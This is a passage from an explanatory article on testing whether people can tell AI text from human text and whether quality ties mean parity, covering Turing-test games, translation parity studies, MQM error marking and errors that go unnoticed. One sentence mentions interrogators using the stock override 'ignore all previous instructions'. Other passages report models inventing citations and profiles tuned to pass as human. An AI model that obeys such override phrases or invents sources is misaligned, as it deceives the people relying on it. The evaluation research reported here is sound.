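Only the practice passages produced a significant overall gain, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Calculated as before, d′ rose to about 0.25. Practice did change what raters looked at, since the share of labels about content doubled to 50 per cent, but it didn't lead many raters to the right answer.

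The researchers advised anyone who has to run small tests like this to include practice examples and ask raters for their reasons. They preferred tests of usefulness, such as asking whether generated advice is helpful or having people write a story with the model's text. That recommendation still holds, but the accuracy figure comes from quick readers of short passages from a 2020 model.

### Five people who use language models for work

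Russell and colleagues first had five freelancers each read 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. They labelled 57 per cent of the machine articles and about 52 per cent of the human ones as machine-written, for a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth edited machine text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with a background like the fifth's, who all did well on the same articles. Together the five frequent users caught 93 per cent of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3.

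The five then read 240 more articles. Some of the machine-written articles came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some from OpenAI's o1-pro, and others had been paraphrased. For the last batch, the researchers listed the giveaways the experts had named and told o1-pro to avoid them. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

A panel's majority vote is more accurate than any one member's judgment. Five independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time will reach a correct majority 99 per cent of the time. The experts' individual accuracy over the 300 articles ranged from about 79 to 96 per cent. One of them took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught none of the 30 articles in the last batch. The others used different clues, such as overused words or quotations that all sounded alike, so the panel still got every article in that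 batch right.

Experience is the most likely reason for the gap between this result and the one from 2021. The four inexperienced freelancers did little better than chance, even though they had the same longer articles (up to 1,000 words), the same $2 per article and the same requirement to defend each answer in a paragraph. The models had also changed since 2021. The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, including words such as "testament" and "crucial" that current chatbots overuse, and someone who reads chatbot prose all day has had plenty of practice spotting them.

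Five people are enough to refute the claim that no human reader could tell these articles apart, but too few to show how common such readers are. Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were factually accurate, and noted that their experts seemed to rely little on accuracy.

### Conversations

When judges can ask questions, the results vary even more. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 185 of its 254 games against real people, the 73 per cent mentioned above, so it passed as human more convincingly than the people did. Interrogators who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked it about half the time, so these interrogators had noticed a real difference but mislabelled it. Their d′ was about −0.86. If we treat the two conversations in a game as separate draws, the limit on win rates implies that the total variation distance between human and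 machine conversation is at least 0.26.

Writing about an earlier test, Rahimov and colleagues argued that a machine should never beat people at seeming human, so a score above 50 per cent shows that something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each party with their own idea of a person, and a model playing a part may fit that idea better than real people do. They add that if two people competed, one of them might also win more than half the time. This explains the score well, but it doesn't make the model indistinguishable from people in general, because a person whom interrogators picked 73 per cent of the time would stand out too.

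LLaMa's overall win rate of 56 per cent is closer to a tie but doesn't establish one, because its 90 per cent interval runs from about 51 to 61 per cent, partly outside the 45-to-55 range. It also averages different results from the two groups, 45 and 65 per cent. Jones and Bergen guarded against random guessing by including ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23 per cent of its games. This shows that the interrogators could spot a crude machine, though they might still have missed a subtle one. GPT-4.5 was no longer available for the fifteen-minute games, and its replacement, GPT-5, won 59 per cent.

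The transcripts are public, so other judges can try the same games. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of conversations into a test for automated judges. Those judges cannot ask questions, which may be a handicap, because interrogators in the live games were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a stock trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions.

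In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail, because models see far less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the written language. They had the model write its own persona prompt. Judges questioned a person and the model for as long as they liked. Over 36 games, they were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

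The researchers scored each game 1, −1 or 0, and the mean score was 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.97. Dividing the standard deviation by √36 gives a standard error of 0.16, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If we count an undecided judgement as half right, this corresponds to an accuracy of 35 to 68 per cent. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Under that rule, a model can pass more easily in a small study than in a large one. Even if Finnish judges could pick the person 65 per cent of the time, a 36-game study would fail to detect this about half the time.

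The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. They gave a verdict after each question, and in 23 of these rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of the 23, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, because the colloquial writer was usually the model. Judges who looked for memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of chatbots, were right more often than wrong. The totals were therefore nearly tied partly because good and bad clues cancelled out, and judges who had learned to distrust colloquial Finnish might have done better.

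In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models in anonymous three-minute group chats, four to a room, and asked everyone, including the models, to identify the humans. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but 17 people are too few to give a reliable rate.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. At a New Zealand university, interrogators questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit, and correctly identified the model in 36 of 37 games. In Turing's original comparison, where a man pretends to be a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the model failed badly by Turing's own standard. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two counts, but the abstract and the analysis both match the figures given here.)

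They suggest that models may have passed in other studies because the time limits were short. Their own data give this little support. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogator was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Models also passed in the fifteen-minute games and in the untimed Finnish ones.

The model and its prompt explain the result at least as well as timing does. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors. That is an unusual way for a student to chat. The related GPT-4o, playing without a persona, won only 21 per cent of its five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's study. Measuring the effect of a time limit would require running the same model and prompt with and without one.

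## Running a quality comparison and deciding whether a tie means parity

A quality comparison can end in a tie because the human and machine texts are equally good, or because the raters missed the difference between them. The average scores look the same either way, so a tester who wants to claim parity has to know how the raters worked and whether they agreed about individual texts.

### Raters who skim

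In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) compared stories by Reddit users with stories by GPT-2, which they expected to do worse. Both sets used the same 200 prompts, and no story was longer than 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

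Workers who saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories in each task gave the two kinds similar average scores. English teachers scored them differently, and so did workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together. The tie therefore resulted from the choice of raters and the task layout rather than equal quality. In Clark and colleagues' authorship test, workers from the same website also did better than chance at distinguishing GPT-2's text from human text.

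Part of the problem was that workers rushed. Amazon's log overstates how long a task takes because workers open several at once and finish them one after another. The researchers therefore measured the time between submissions. One worker who averaged 360 seconds per task in the log had a median of 13 seconds between submissions, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. Dropping everyone with a median under 40 seconds removed 42 per cent of the ratings on average, and stricter entry requirements barely changed that share.

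Scores also varied from day to day. Three groups of equally qualified workers rated the same human stories on three different days, and their average likability scores were 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42. A tester who had human stories rated on the first day and machine stories on the second could have reported a machine win that came entirely from the change of workers. Having the same people rate both kinds of text in random order prevents this.

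Judging quality is hard even for better raters. The teachers spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on the human ones and agreed less about them. But not every question needs an expert. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, describes crowd workers as suitable for judging some aspects of quality but poor at judging whether a text is useful or repeats itself.

### Two ways to reach 50 per cent

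Suppose a tester collects one human and one machine answer to each of 200 prompts, and ten raters each pick the better answer in every pair. They pick the machine's answer in half of the 2,000 comparisons. Two very different patterns of ratings could produce that result.

In the first data set, each rater is as likely to pick the machine's answer as the person's on every pair. Most pairs get a vote of 5–5, 6–4 or 4–6, and the tester should expect fewer than one unanimous vote in the whole set. In the second, all ten raters pick the machine's answer on 100 pairs and the person's answer on the other 100. Only the first data set shows that raters cannot rank the texts. In the second, they agree on every pair, and the machine is better on half the prompts and worse on the other half.

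With one rating per pair, the tester would have 200 choices in either case, split about evenly, and no way to tell which data set she had. A second rating is enough to reveal the difference. If a share *p* of all raters would pick the machine's answer in some pair, two random raters make the same choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Averaged over pairs with an overall win rate of 50 per cent, this comes to

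chance that two raters agree = ½ + 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of *p*, which measures how much *p* differs from pair to pair. It is 0 in the first data set and ¼ in the second.

| How raters split on each pair | Machine win rate | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 on every pair | 50% | 50% |
| 70–30, half the pairs each way | 50% | 58% |
| 90–10, half the pairs each way | 50% | 82% |
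| 100–0, half the pairs each way | 50% | 100% |

The second row is easy to mistake for the first. Two raters agree only 58 per cent of the time, but a majority of eleven raters would pick the more popular answer 92 per cent of the time, so every pair can be ranked. A tester needs about 300 pairs with two ratings each to tell 58 per cent agreement from 50 per cent, by the same NIST formula that gives the size of an authorship test.

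Many studies report agreement as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, an observed 58 per cent gives a kappa of 0.16. Raters with a low kappa may therefore still be able to rank, as long as there are enough of them.

Agreement between raters can overstate or understate how much their choices reflect real preferences. If everyone sees the machine's answer on the left and people tend to favour the left, they will agree because of its position, so each rater needs a fresh random order. If half the raters always like the machine's style and the other half always dislike it, two random raters will agree only half the time, as if they were flipping coins, even though each person is consistent. Showing some pairs to the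 same rater again a week later would reveal this consistency.

### Microsoft's parity claim of 2018

The best-documented claim of quality parity comes from Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft, who tested their system on Chinese–English news translation. They did not trust the existing professional translations, so they commissioned new ones to compare with the system's. Their bilingual raters were crowd workers, so they mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters. They also standardised each rater's scores to correct for differences in strictness. Their best system's scores did not differ significantly from the professionals' and were significantly higher than those of non-professional translators.

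This followed the usual practice of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Microsoft also published its data, and two teams used the same translations to check whether a different test would also show a tie.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that single sentences gave raters too little context. They hired professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience to choose between the human and the machine version, with ties allowed. Four saw the Chinese source and judged which translation expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and judged which text was better English. All eight rated both single sentences and whole articles, but the researchers discarded the sentence ratings of two people in each group because those sentences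 overlapped with the articles they rated.

| Question and unit | Human better | Tie | Machine better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 19 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 22 | 74 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 36 | 66 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 57 | 44 |

The first row reproduces Microsoft's tie, since 86 against 103 is not a significant difference. But if we leave out tied judgements and treat the rest as independent, the 90 per cent interval for the human share runs from about 40 to 51 per cent, so the result would have failed an equivalence test with a range of 45 to 55 per cent. With whole articles, the human translation wins 58 per cent of the decided cases, which is significantly more than half. The change between the rows is also larger than chance would easily explain, though only two people judged the sentences and four judged the articles.

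One translated article, about a phone app, shows how context helps raters. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" every time, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who saw only one sentence could not tell that the name changed. Such inconsistencies were to be expected, because Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately.

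The last row of the table also shows why a tester should publish the number of ties. Raters favoured the human version in 69 per cent of the judgements in which they had a preference, and they rated it at least as good as the machine's in 156 of all 200 judgements. Counting a tie as half a win gives the machine a score of 36 per cent. Yet somebody could still advertise the machine's version as "equal or better in half of all cases", because raters found it at least as good in 101 judgements. Forcing raters to choose would eliminate ties, but it would also turn every "no difference" into a guess.

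Kappa in this study ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, so raters agreed somewhat more often than they would by chance. This suggests raters could rank some of the pairs even where the totals were nearly level.

The other team, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), looked at where the Chinese text came from. *Attaining the Unattainable?* pointed out that half of the 2,001 test sentences were originally in English. Somebody had translated them into Chinese for an earlier competition, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the vocabulary in the originally Chinese half was about 13 per cent more varied on a standard measure.

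Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, in their original order and with the neighbouring source sentences in view. TrueSkill, a method that turns many wins and losses into one score for each competitor, gave these results:

| Source sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
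| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers only | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |
| Originally Chinese, translators only | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |

Google's translations came far behind in every row. The professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine than the researchers did, and they agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130). Two translators are very few, but Toral and colleagues also re-examined the crowd workers' original scores. In those scores, the human translations were significantly ahead for sentences originally written in Chinese but had no lead for sentences originally written in English. Microsoft's own data therefore contained evidence against parity, but mixing the two kinds of source text had hidden it.

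The two teams later combined their work in Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. They found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations, and attributed the parity finding to the design of the evaluation. They also discuss an English–Czech system that significantly outscored its human reference at the 2018 conference. The organisers warned readers not to take that result as evidence of parity.

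### Marking errors instead of giving a score

An overall score does not show why a rater chose it. A rater who gives a translation 80 out of 100 may have found a mistranslation, disliked the style or not read to the end. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error in the text, assigns it to a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rates its severity. A formula then converts these annotations into a score.

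Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these weights:

| Type of error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A segment is usually a sentence. If a translated recipe asks for 210 g of rice instead of 120 g, has one clumsy phrase and misplaces a comma, it scores 5 + 1 + 0.1, or 6.1 points, and lower is better. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings while still separating the systems. That weight is sensible for comparing systems, but it counts one wrong quantity the same as five clumsy phrases. Anyone testing recipes or drug leaflets should set a separate limit on dangerous errors.

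They applied this to translations from the 2020 WMT competition, ten for each of two language pairs, including several by people. Three professional translators marked every segment with the whole document available. The rankings changed sharply:

| Translation | Official rank | MQM rank | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, human A | not rated | 1 | 3.43 |
| Chinese–English, human B | 9 | 2 | 3.62 |
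| Chinese–English, best machine | 1 | 3 | 5.03 |
| English–German, human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English–German, human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| English–German, human P | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| English–German, best machine | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |

In the official Chinese–English ranking, Human B came last of nine translations, behind all eight machines. The raters for that language pair were crowd workers who compared each translation with another human translation rather than with the Chinese source, and they gave less than one usable rating per segment on average.

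Freitag and colleagues collected data that help show whether the professional translators or the error marking changed the order. They had crowd workers and a different group of professional translators give overall scores on the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers ranked the human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked them first and second. Professional raters were therefore enough to restore the human lead, and marking errors made that lead easier to see.

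Because MQM points stand for errors, a tester can also choose a parity margin that readers can understand as a number of errors. A margin of half a point per segment, for example, allows one extra major error in every ten segments. Neither language pair was at parity by that standard in 2020. The Chinese–English gap of 1.41 points equals one extra major error in every three or four segments, and the English–German gap of 0.61 points equals one in about every eight.

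The human translators also differed in quality. In English–German, human P had nearly twice as many error points as human B. A machine that scored 1.0 would have beaten one professional and lost to another, so "as good as a human translation" means little unless the tester specifies which translation and how many errors careful raters found in it.

### Where machine translation now wins

By 2025, machine translations were beating human ones in many languages, though the strength of the evidence varies. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the competition harder, because easy texts produce ties when every system translates them well. For news, speech and social media, they used a program that predicts from the source text how badly systems will translate it, and kept the hardest documents. Raters then judged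 the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

Raters worked with whole documents or long passages of them. For most language pairs they marked errors and then gave each segment, typically a paragraph, a score from 0 to 100. For two pairs they used MQM. Fifteen pairs included a human translation:

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
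| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowd workers |
| Japanese–Chinese (error points) | 3.5 | 4.4 | Professional translators |
| English–Korean (error points) | 1.9 | 2.5 | Professional translators |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected crowd workers |
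| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected crowd workers |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University staff and students |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected crowd workers |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University staff and students |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected crowd workers |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University staff and students |
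| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowd workers |

The human translation was significantly better than every machine in the first five language pairs. In English–Korean, it shared first place with two systems. This counts as a tie only under the weak 2018 definition, because the observed gap of 0.6 points is wider than a half-point margin. In each of the other nine pairs, at least one machine was significantly better than the human translation.

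Professional translators or linguists rated five of the six language pairs in which the human translation came first or tied for first, but only one of the nine that a machine won. This fits the earlier finding that experts see more of a difference, but expertise may not be the reason, because the languages also differ. There is far less text for training machines in Icelandic and Estonian than in Chinese or Russian.

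Some of the nine wins are based on weak evidence. Czech–German and English–Czech each had only one rater. Two people rated English–Ukrainian, spending 23 seconds on a segment of about 100 words. In English–Maasai, the machine won with a score of 9.8 out of 100, so the human translation it beat was unusable.

The English–Chinese result is the best supported of the nine. Thirty-nine raters with professional experience spent about a minute and a half on each segment, and ten systems ranked above the human translation. However, agreement between raters was low, with a correlation of 0.23.

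The English–Serbian result also held when a machine translation researcher re-rated 40 documents. She found that the official raters had overlooked words that don't exist in Serbian and marked correct passages as errors. The human translation probably deserved a higher rank, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still clearly beat it. Since error marking gives no credit for good writing, she also marked unusually idiomatic passages. These made up about 4 per cent of the human translation and 3.5 per cent of Gemini's.

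The human references in this competition came from professional agencies, a different one for each sponsor. Kocmi and colleagues note that the references may contain errors and did not go through the rounds of editing that a sworn translation or a published novel would. The Russian reference looks weak, since raters gave it only 70.5 points and it had the lowest average in an automatic check. A machine that beats it has beaten an ordinary commercial translation of a difficult text. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of what a good translator could do with more time.

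Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave raters far more time. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in 497 English–Russian segments, each with eight translations, one of them human. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation, compared with 34 seconds for the official raters in the 2024 competition. The translators found 4.66 errors per segment, and the official raters found 0.65. The study covered only this language pair and systems from 2024.

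That difference decided whether the comparison ended in a tie. On the same segments, seven of the eight versions were statistically tied on the official overall scores, while the translators' scores sorted the eight into seven distinct groups. A third set of raters, with good English but no required translation training, followed the official method at their own pace and found 3.34 errors per segment, so care and time accounted for much of the difference even without a new method. Some of the extra errors may be matters of opinion, since this third group marked only about half of the errors the translators marked.

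The translators also scored accuracy and fluency separately, from 1 to 100:

| Version | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer, a translation system | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |

The human translation and Dubformer's have almost equal scores on average. But the machine conveyed the meaning better and the person wrote better Russian, so a reader would have reason to choose the machine for a contract and the person for a novel. Under MQM, which counts mostly accuracy errors, Dubformer did significantly better, with 8.21 error points per segment against 9.38 for the human reference. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among the eight tested, but it placed sixth for accuracy and third for fluency, so the results don't favor their employer.

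## How a text passes as human and still contains errors

Popov and colleagues' comparison of hurried and careful raters showed that people can miss errors even when their job is to mark them. Raters in an authorship test miss errors even more easily, because they are trying to judge who wrote the text.

Suppose a language model writes this for a local newsletter:

> My two learned to swim at Marsh Lane, so I was gutted when it shut in March 2019. A council survey the year before, *Swimming in the Borough*, found that 240 of the 600 families asked, or 45 per cent, went every week. We had my youngest's birthday party there in August 2019, and she still talks about the wave machine.

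The note contains three errors. 240 out of 600 is 40 per cent, nobody can hold a party in a pool that closed five months earlier, and the council never ran the survey. The note can still pass as human, in four steps:

1. Raters judge authorship mostly from surface cues, and the cues here suggest a parent.
2. The errors leave those cues intact.
3. People make errors too, so a rater who notices one learns little about who wrote the note.
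4. Finding the errors takes checking, which an authorship test does not ask for.

### The cues that suggest a person

Clark and colleagues' raters cited form almost twice as often as content when explaining their guesses. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, measured which cues people use and whether the cues work. They collected real self-presentations, the short descriptions that people write of themselves for job applications, dating sites and home-rental sites such as Airbnb, and generated others with customised language models. In their six experiments, mentioned earlier, people did little better than chance. Paying people for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback made almost no difference.

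The participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.07. People who guess at random don't agree, so these participants must have shared some cues, and the cues must have been poor ones. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a machine with the features that machine profiles really had:

| Feature of the profile | What people took it to mean | What it indicated |
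|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical problems | Machine | Human |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | Machine | Human |
| First-person words, family topics | Human | Neither |

When participants explained their judgements, 40 per cent of the explanations mentioned content, mostly the topic, such as family or life experience. A topic is still a surface cue, because a rater can see that a profile mentions a daughter without checking whether she exists.

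The researchers then trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used them to assemble a set of machine profiles that scored well. New participants judged these profiles human 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for ordinary machine profiles and 51.7 per cent for real people's profiles. The tuned profiles therefore passed as human more often than real ones did, although nothing in the tuning made them more accurate. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model needs no extra intelligence to generate a profile that mentions family.

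The pool note has the same cues: "my two", "my youngest" and a birthday party. A more practiced reader might use better cues, as the experts in Russell and colleagues' study did, but those experts' most common clue was vocabulary, which doesn't help a reader check the percentage or the survey.

### Errors that leave the prose intact

Changing 45 per cent to 40 would not alter the note's tone, grammar or length. The contradiction between the two dates is just as hard to see, because each date is plausible alone. The dates are two sentences apart in the note, but in a longer article they might be three paragraphs apart, and the reader would have to remember March when she got to August.

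Invented sources look real because they are made of realistic parts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes several patterns in language models' citations of publications that don't exist. Some pair a real journal or conference with a title it never published. Others list surnames common in the field as coauthors who never wrote together, or slightly reword the title of a real paper.

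A text can also cite a real source and misreport it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) tested systems that search the web and write long financial reports with citations. One report gives February 2024 as the date when Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation of Amazon, but the government page it cites gives 3 November. The sentence is fluent, specific and correctly formatted, and a reader can find the mistake only by opening the link. The researchers report that they could not verify 10 to 20 per cent of claims from the cited sources. Not all of those claims are false. One, about the price of a takeover, is true, but the researchers could find no trace of the page it cites, even in a web archive.

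### Why an error is weak evidence of a machine

Human writers also make errors in fluent prose. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Only four concerned grammar, while 57 concerned wrong names, 29 wrong numbers and 24 wrong dates. The low grammar count doesn't show that journalists rarely make grammatical mistakes, because editors can see those without checking any facts and remove them before publication. The errors that reach readers are mostly ones that don't affect how well the prose reads.

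A rater can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that a text with a particular kind of error came from a machine. If half the texts in a test are machine-written, the probability is *m* / (*m* + *h*), where *m* is the share of machine texts with that kind of error and *h* is the share of human texts with it. If 30 per cent of machine notes and 20 per cent of human notes contained a wrong percentage, a note with that error would have a 60 per cent chance of being machine-written.

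Jakesch and colleagues' data give measured values for *m* and *h*. Another 1,300 people read the profiles without guessing who wrote them, and marked any that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They marked 13.6 per cent of machine profiles and 9.6 per cent of human ones as nonsensical, so that mark raises the chance of a machine author from 50 to 59 per cent. Most profiles don't have it, though, and a judge who relied on it alone would be right only 52 per cent of the time. They marked 14.8 per cent of machine profiles and 19.6 per cent of human ones as ungrammatical, so that mark lowers the chance of a machine author to 43 per cent.

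Some factual errors also suggest that a person wrote the text. The Nikkei corrections included 49 mistakes of three kinds: a wrong character with the same pronunciation, a wrong number of digits (two tons instead of twenty thousand), and a wrong unit or period. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such mistake in 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors. The comparison is rough, because the machine errors came from short answers to questions, and those in one collection were deliberately induced. But a rater who treats every wrong number as a sign of a machine will often be wrong.

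A parent could easily have written 45 for 40, or misremembered the year of a party. The invented survey is more suspicious, since a parent has little reason to make up a title. But a rater can use that clue only if she knows the survey is invented.

### Checking that nobody asked for

An authorship test gives a rater no reason to check for these errors. She could check the percentage in a few seconds and catch the contradiction by comparing two dates. Searching for the survey on the council's website could take half an hour, and failing to find it would not prove that it doesn't exist.

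Experts also leave references unchecked, and their expertise then does little to help them catch errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. Two of the citations listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author, which anyone who read the reference list could have caught. The collection includes only citations that got through, so it can't show what share the reviewers missed.

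Asking people to check helps, but they still miss many errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with the accepted human answers and official documentation, and found that 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. Few of the errors were obvious. Only 2 per cent of the faults in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, the programming equivalent of grammar mistakes, while 48 per cent were logic errors.

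Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared human and ChatGPT answers to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes, which was enough for about five questions each, and could search the web and run the code. They rated the correctness of each answer, said which they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. Across 56 pairs of answers:

| What Kabir and colleagues measured | Share |
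|---|---|
| Wrong ChatGPT answers that participants failed to recognise as wrong | 39.34% |
| Comparisons in which participants preferred ChatGPT's answer | 34.82% |
| Preferred ChatGPT answers that were wrong | 77.27% |
| Correct guesses about which answer came from ChatGPT | 80.75% |

The third figure, 77 per cent, suggests that correctness did little to guide the choices that went to ChatGPT, although participants preferred the human answers overall. It doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so participants who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer in roughly 62 per cent of the cases where they chose ChatGPT. With about twenty such choices, the difference between 62 and 77 per cent could be chance.

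ChatGPT's answers did not pass as human in this study, because participants recognised them by their formal language, tidy structure and length. Yet seven of the twelve said that the thorough, readable explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Polished writing can therefore reveal a machine and still make its errors convincing. The 52 per cent figure comes from a 2022 model and can't be used to judge current ones, but people will probably still struggle to spot errors that they can find only by running code or reading documentation.

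### What trained raters found in GPT-3's news

Clark and colleagues reported that crowd workers could not tell GPT-3's text from human text. Soon after, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a method in which crowd workers mark the errors in a text instead of guessing who wrote it.

Each paragraph continued the opening sentence of a news article from January 2020. Some were the articles' real continuations, and others came from GPT-3 or older models. The workers didn't know which were which. They first took a training course that paid $40, and had to score at least 90 out of 100. They then highlighted each problem in a paragraph, assigned it one of ten types, rated its severity and explained it. With ten workers per paragraph, Dou and colleagues collected 41,862 marked spans of text in 1,308 paragraphs.

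With standard settings, GPT-3's paragraphs contained more incoherent passages, breaches of common sense, problems of grammar and usage, and statements that workers knew to be false than the human paragraphs did. They also strayed from the topic more often. Workers who marked errors therefore found differences that workers who guessed the author had missed. But the two teams used different passages, and Dou and colleagues' workers had far more training, so the change of question may not fully explain why the results differed.

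However, when Dou and colleagues tried fourteen settings of GPT-3, the best produced as few apparent error spans as human text. In that setting, the model always chose the most probable next word, with a penalty for words it had already used. Without the penalty, the same setting did worse than the larger version of GPT-2. The best setting's result may also be partly luck, because it was picked from fourteen and judged on only 51 paragraphs.

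The study counted only apparent errors. If workers could not tell whether a statement was true, they marked it "Needs Google", and the researchers told them not to look it up. The error count leaves these marks out. The invented survey in the pool note would have been marked "Needs Google" and not counted as an error. GPT-3 at its best therefore matched human writers on errors that a reader can see without references, but the study can't show whether it matched them on facts.

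Even trained workers missed many visible errors. Dou and colleagues found that, on average, a worker marked 35 per cent of the words the other nine had marked as repetition, 14 per cent of those marked as bad arithmetic and 9 per cent of those marked as self-contradiction. These figures probably understate how much a worker catches, because some of the other workers' marks will have been mistaken. Still, they suggest that a lone reader would probably miss the impossible party.

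### Specialists and the research reports of 2025

Newer models make fewer mistakes that ordinary readers can spot, so specialists are needed to audit their text. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) audited reports from three systems that search the literature and write long answers to research questions. The systems ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba.

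The raters were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote six questions in an area where they had published as lead author, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers drew 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. They also mixed in hidden test claims with known answers. Most were real sentences that the researchers had altered to contain a realistic error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The rest were true. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

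The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set correctly (60.8 per cent), on questions they had written themselves. Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent. The 87 correct judgements could have included anywhere from none to all of the 23 true claims, so the students caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, a recall of 53 to 73 per cent.

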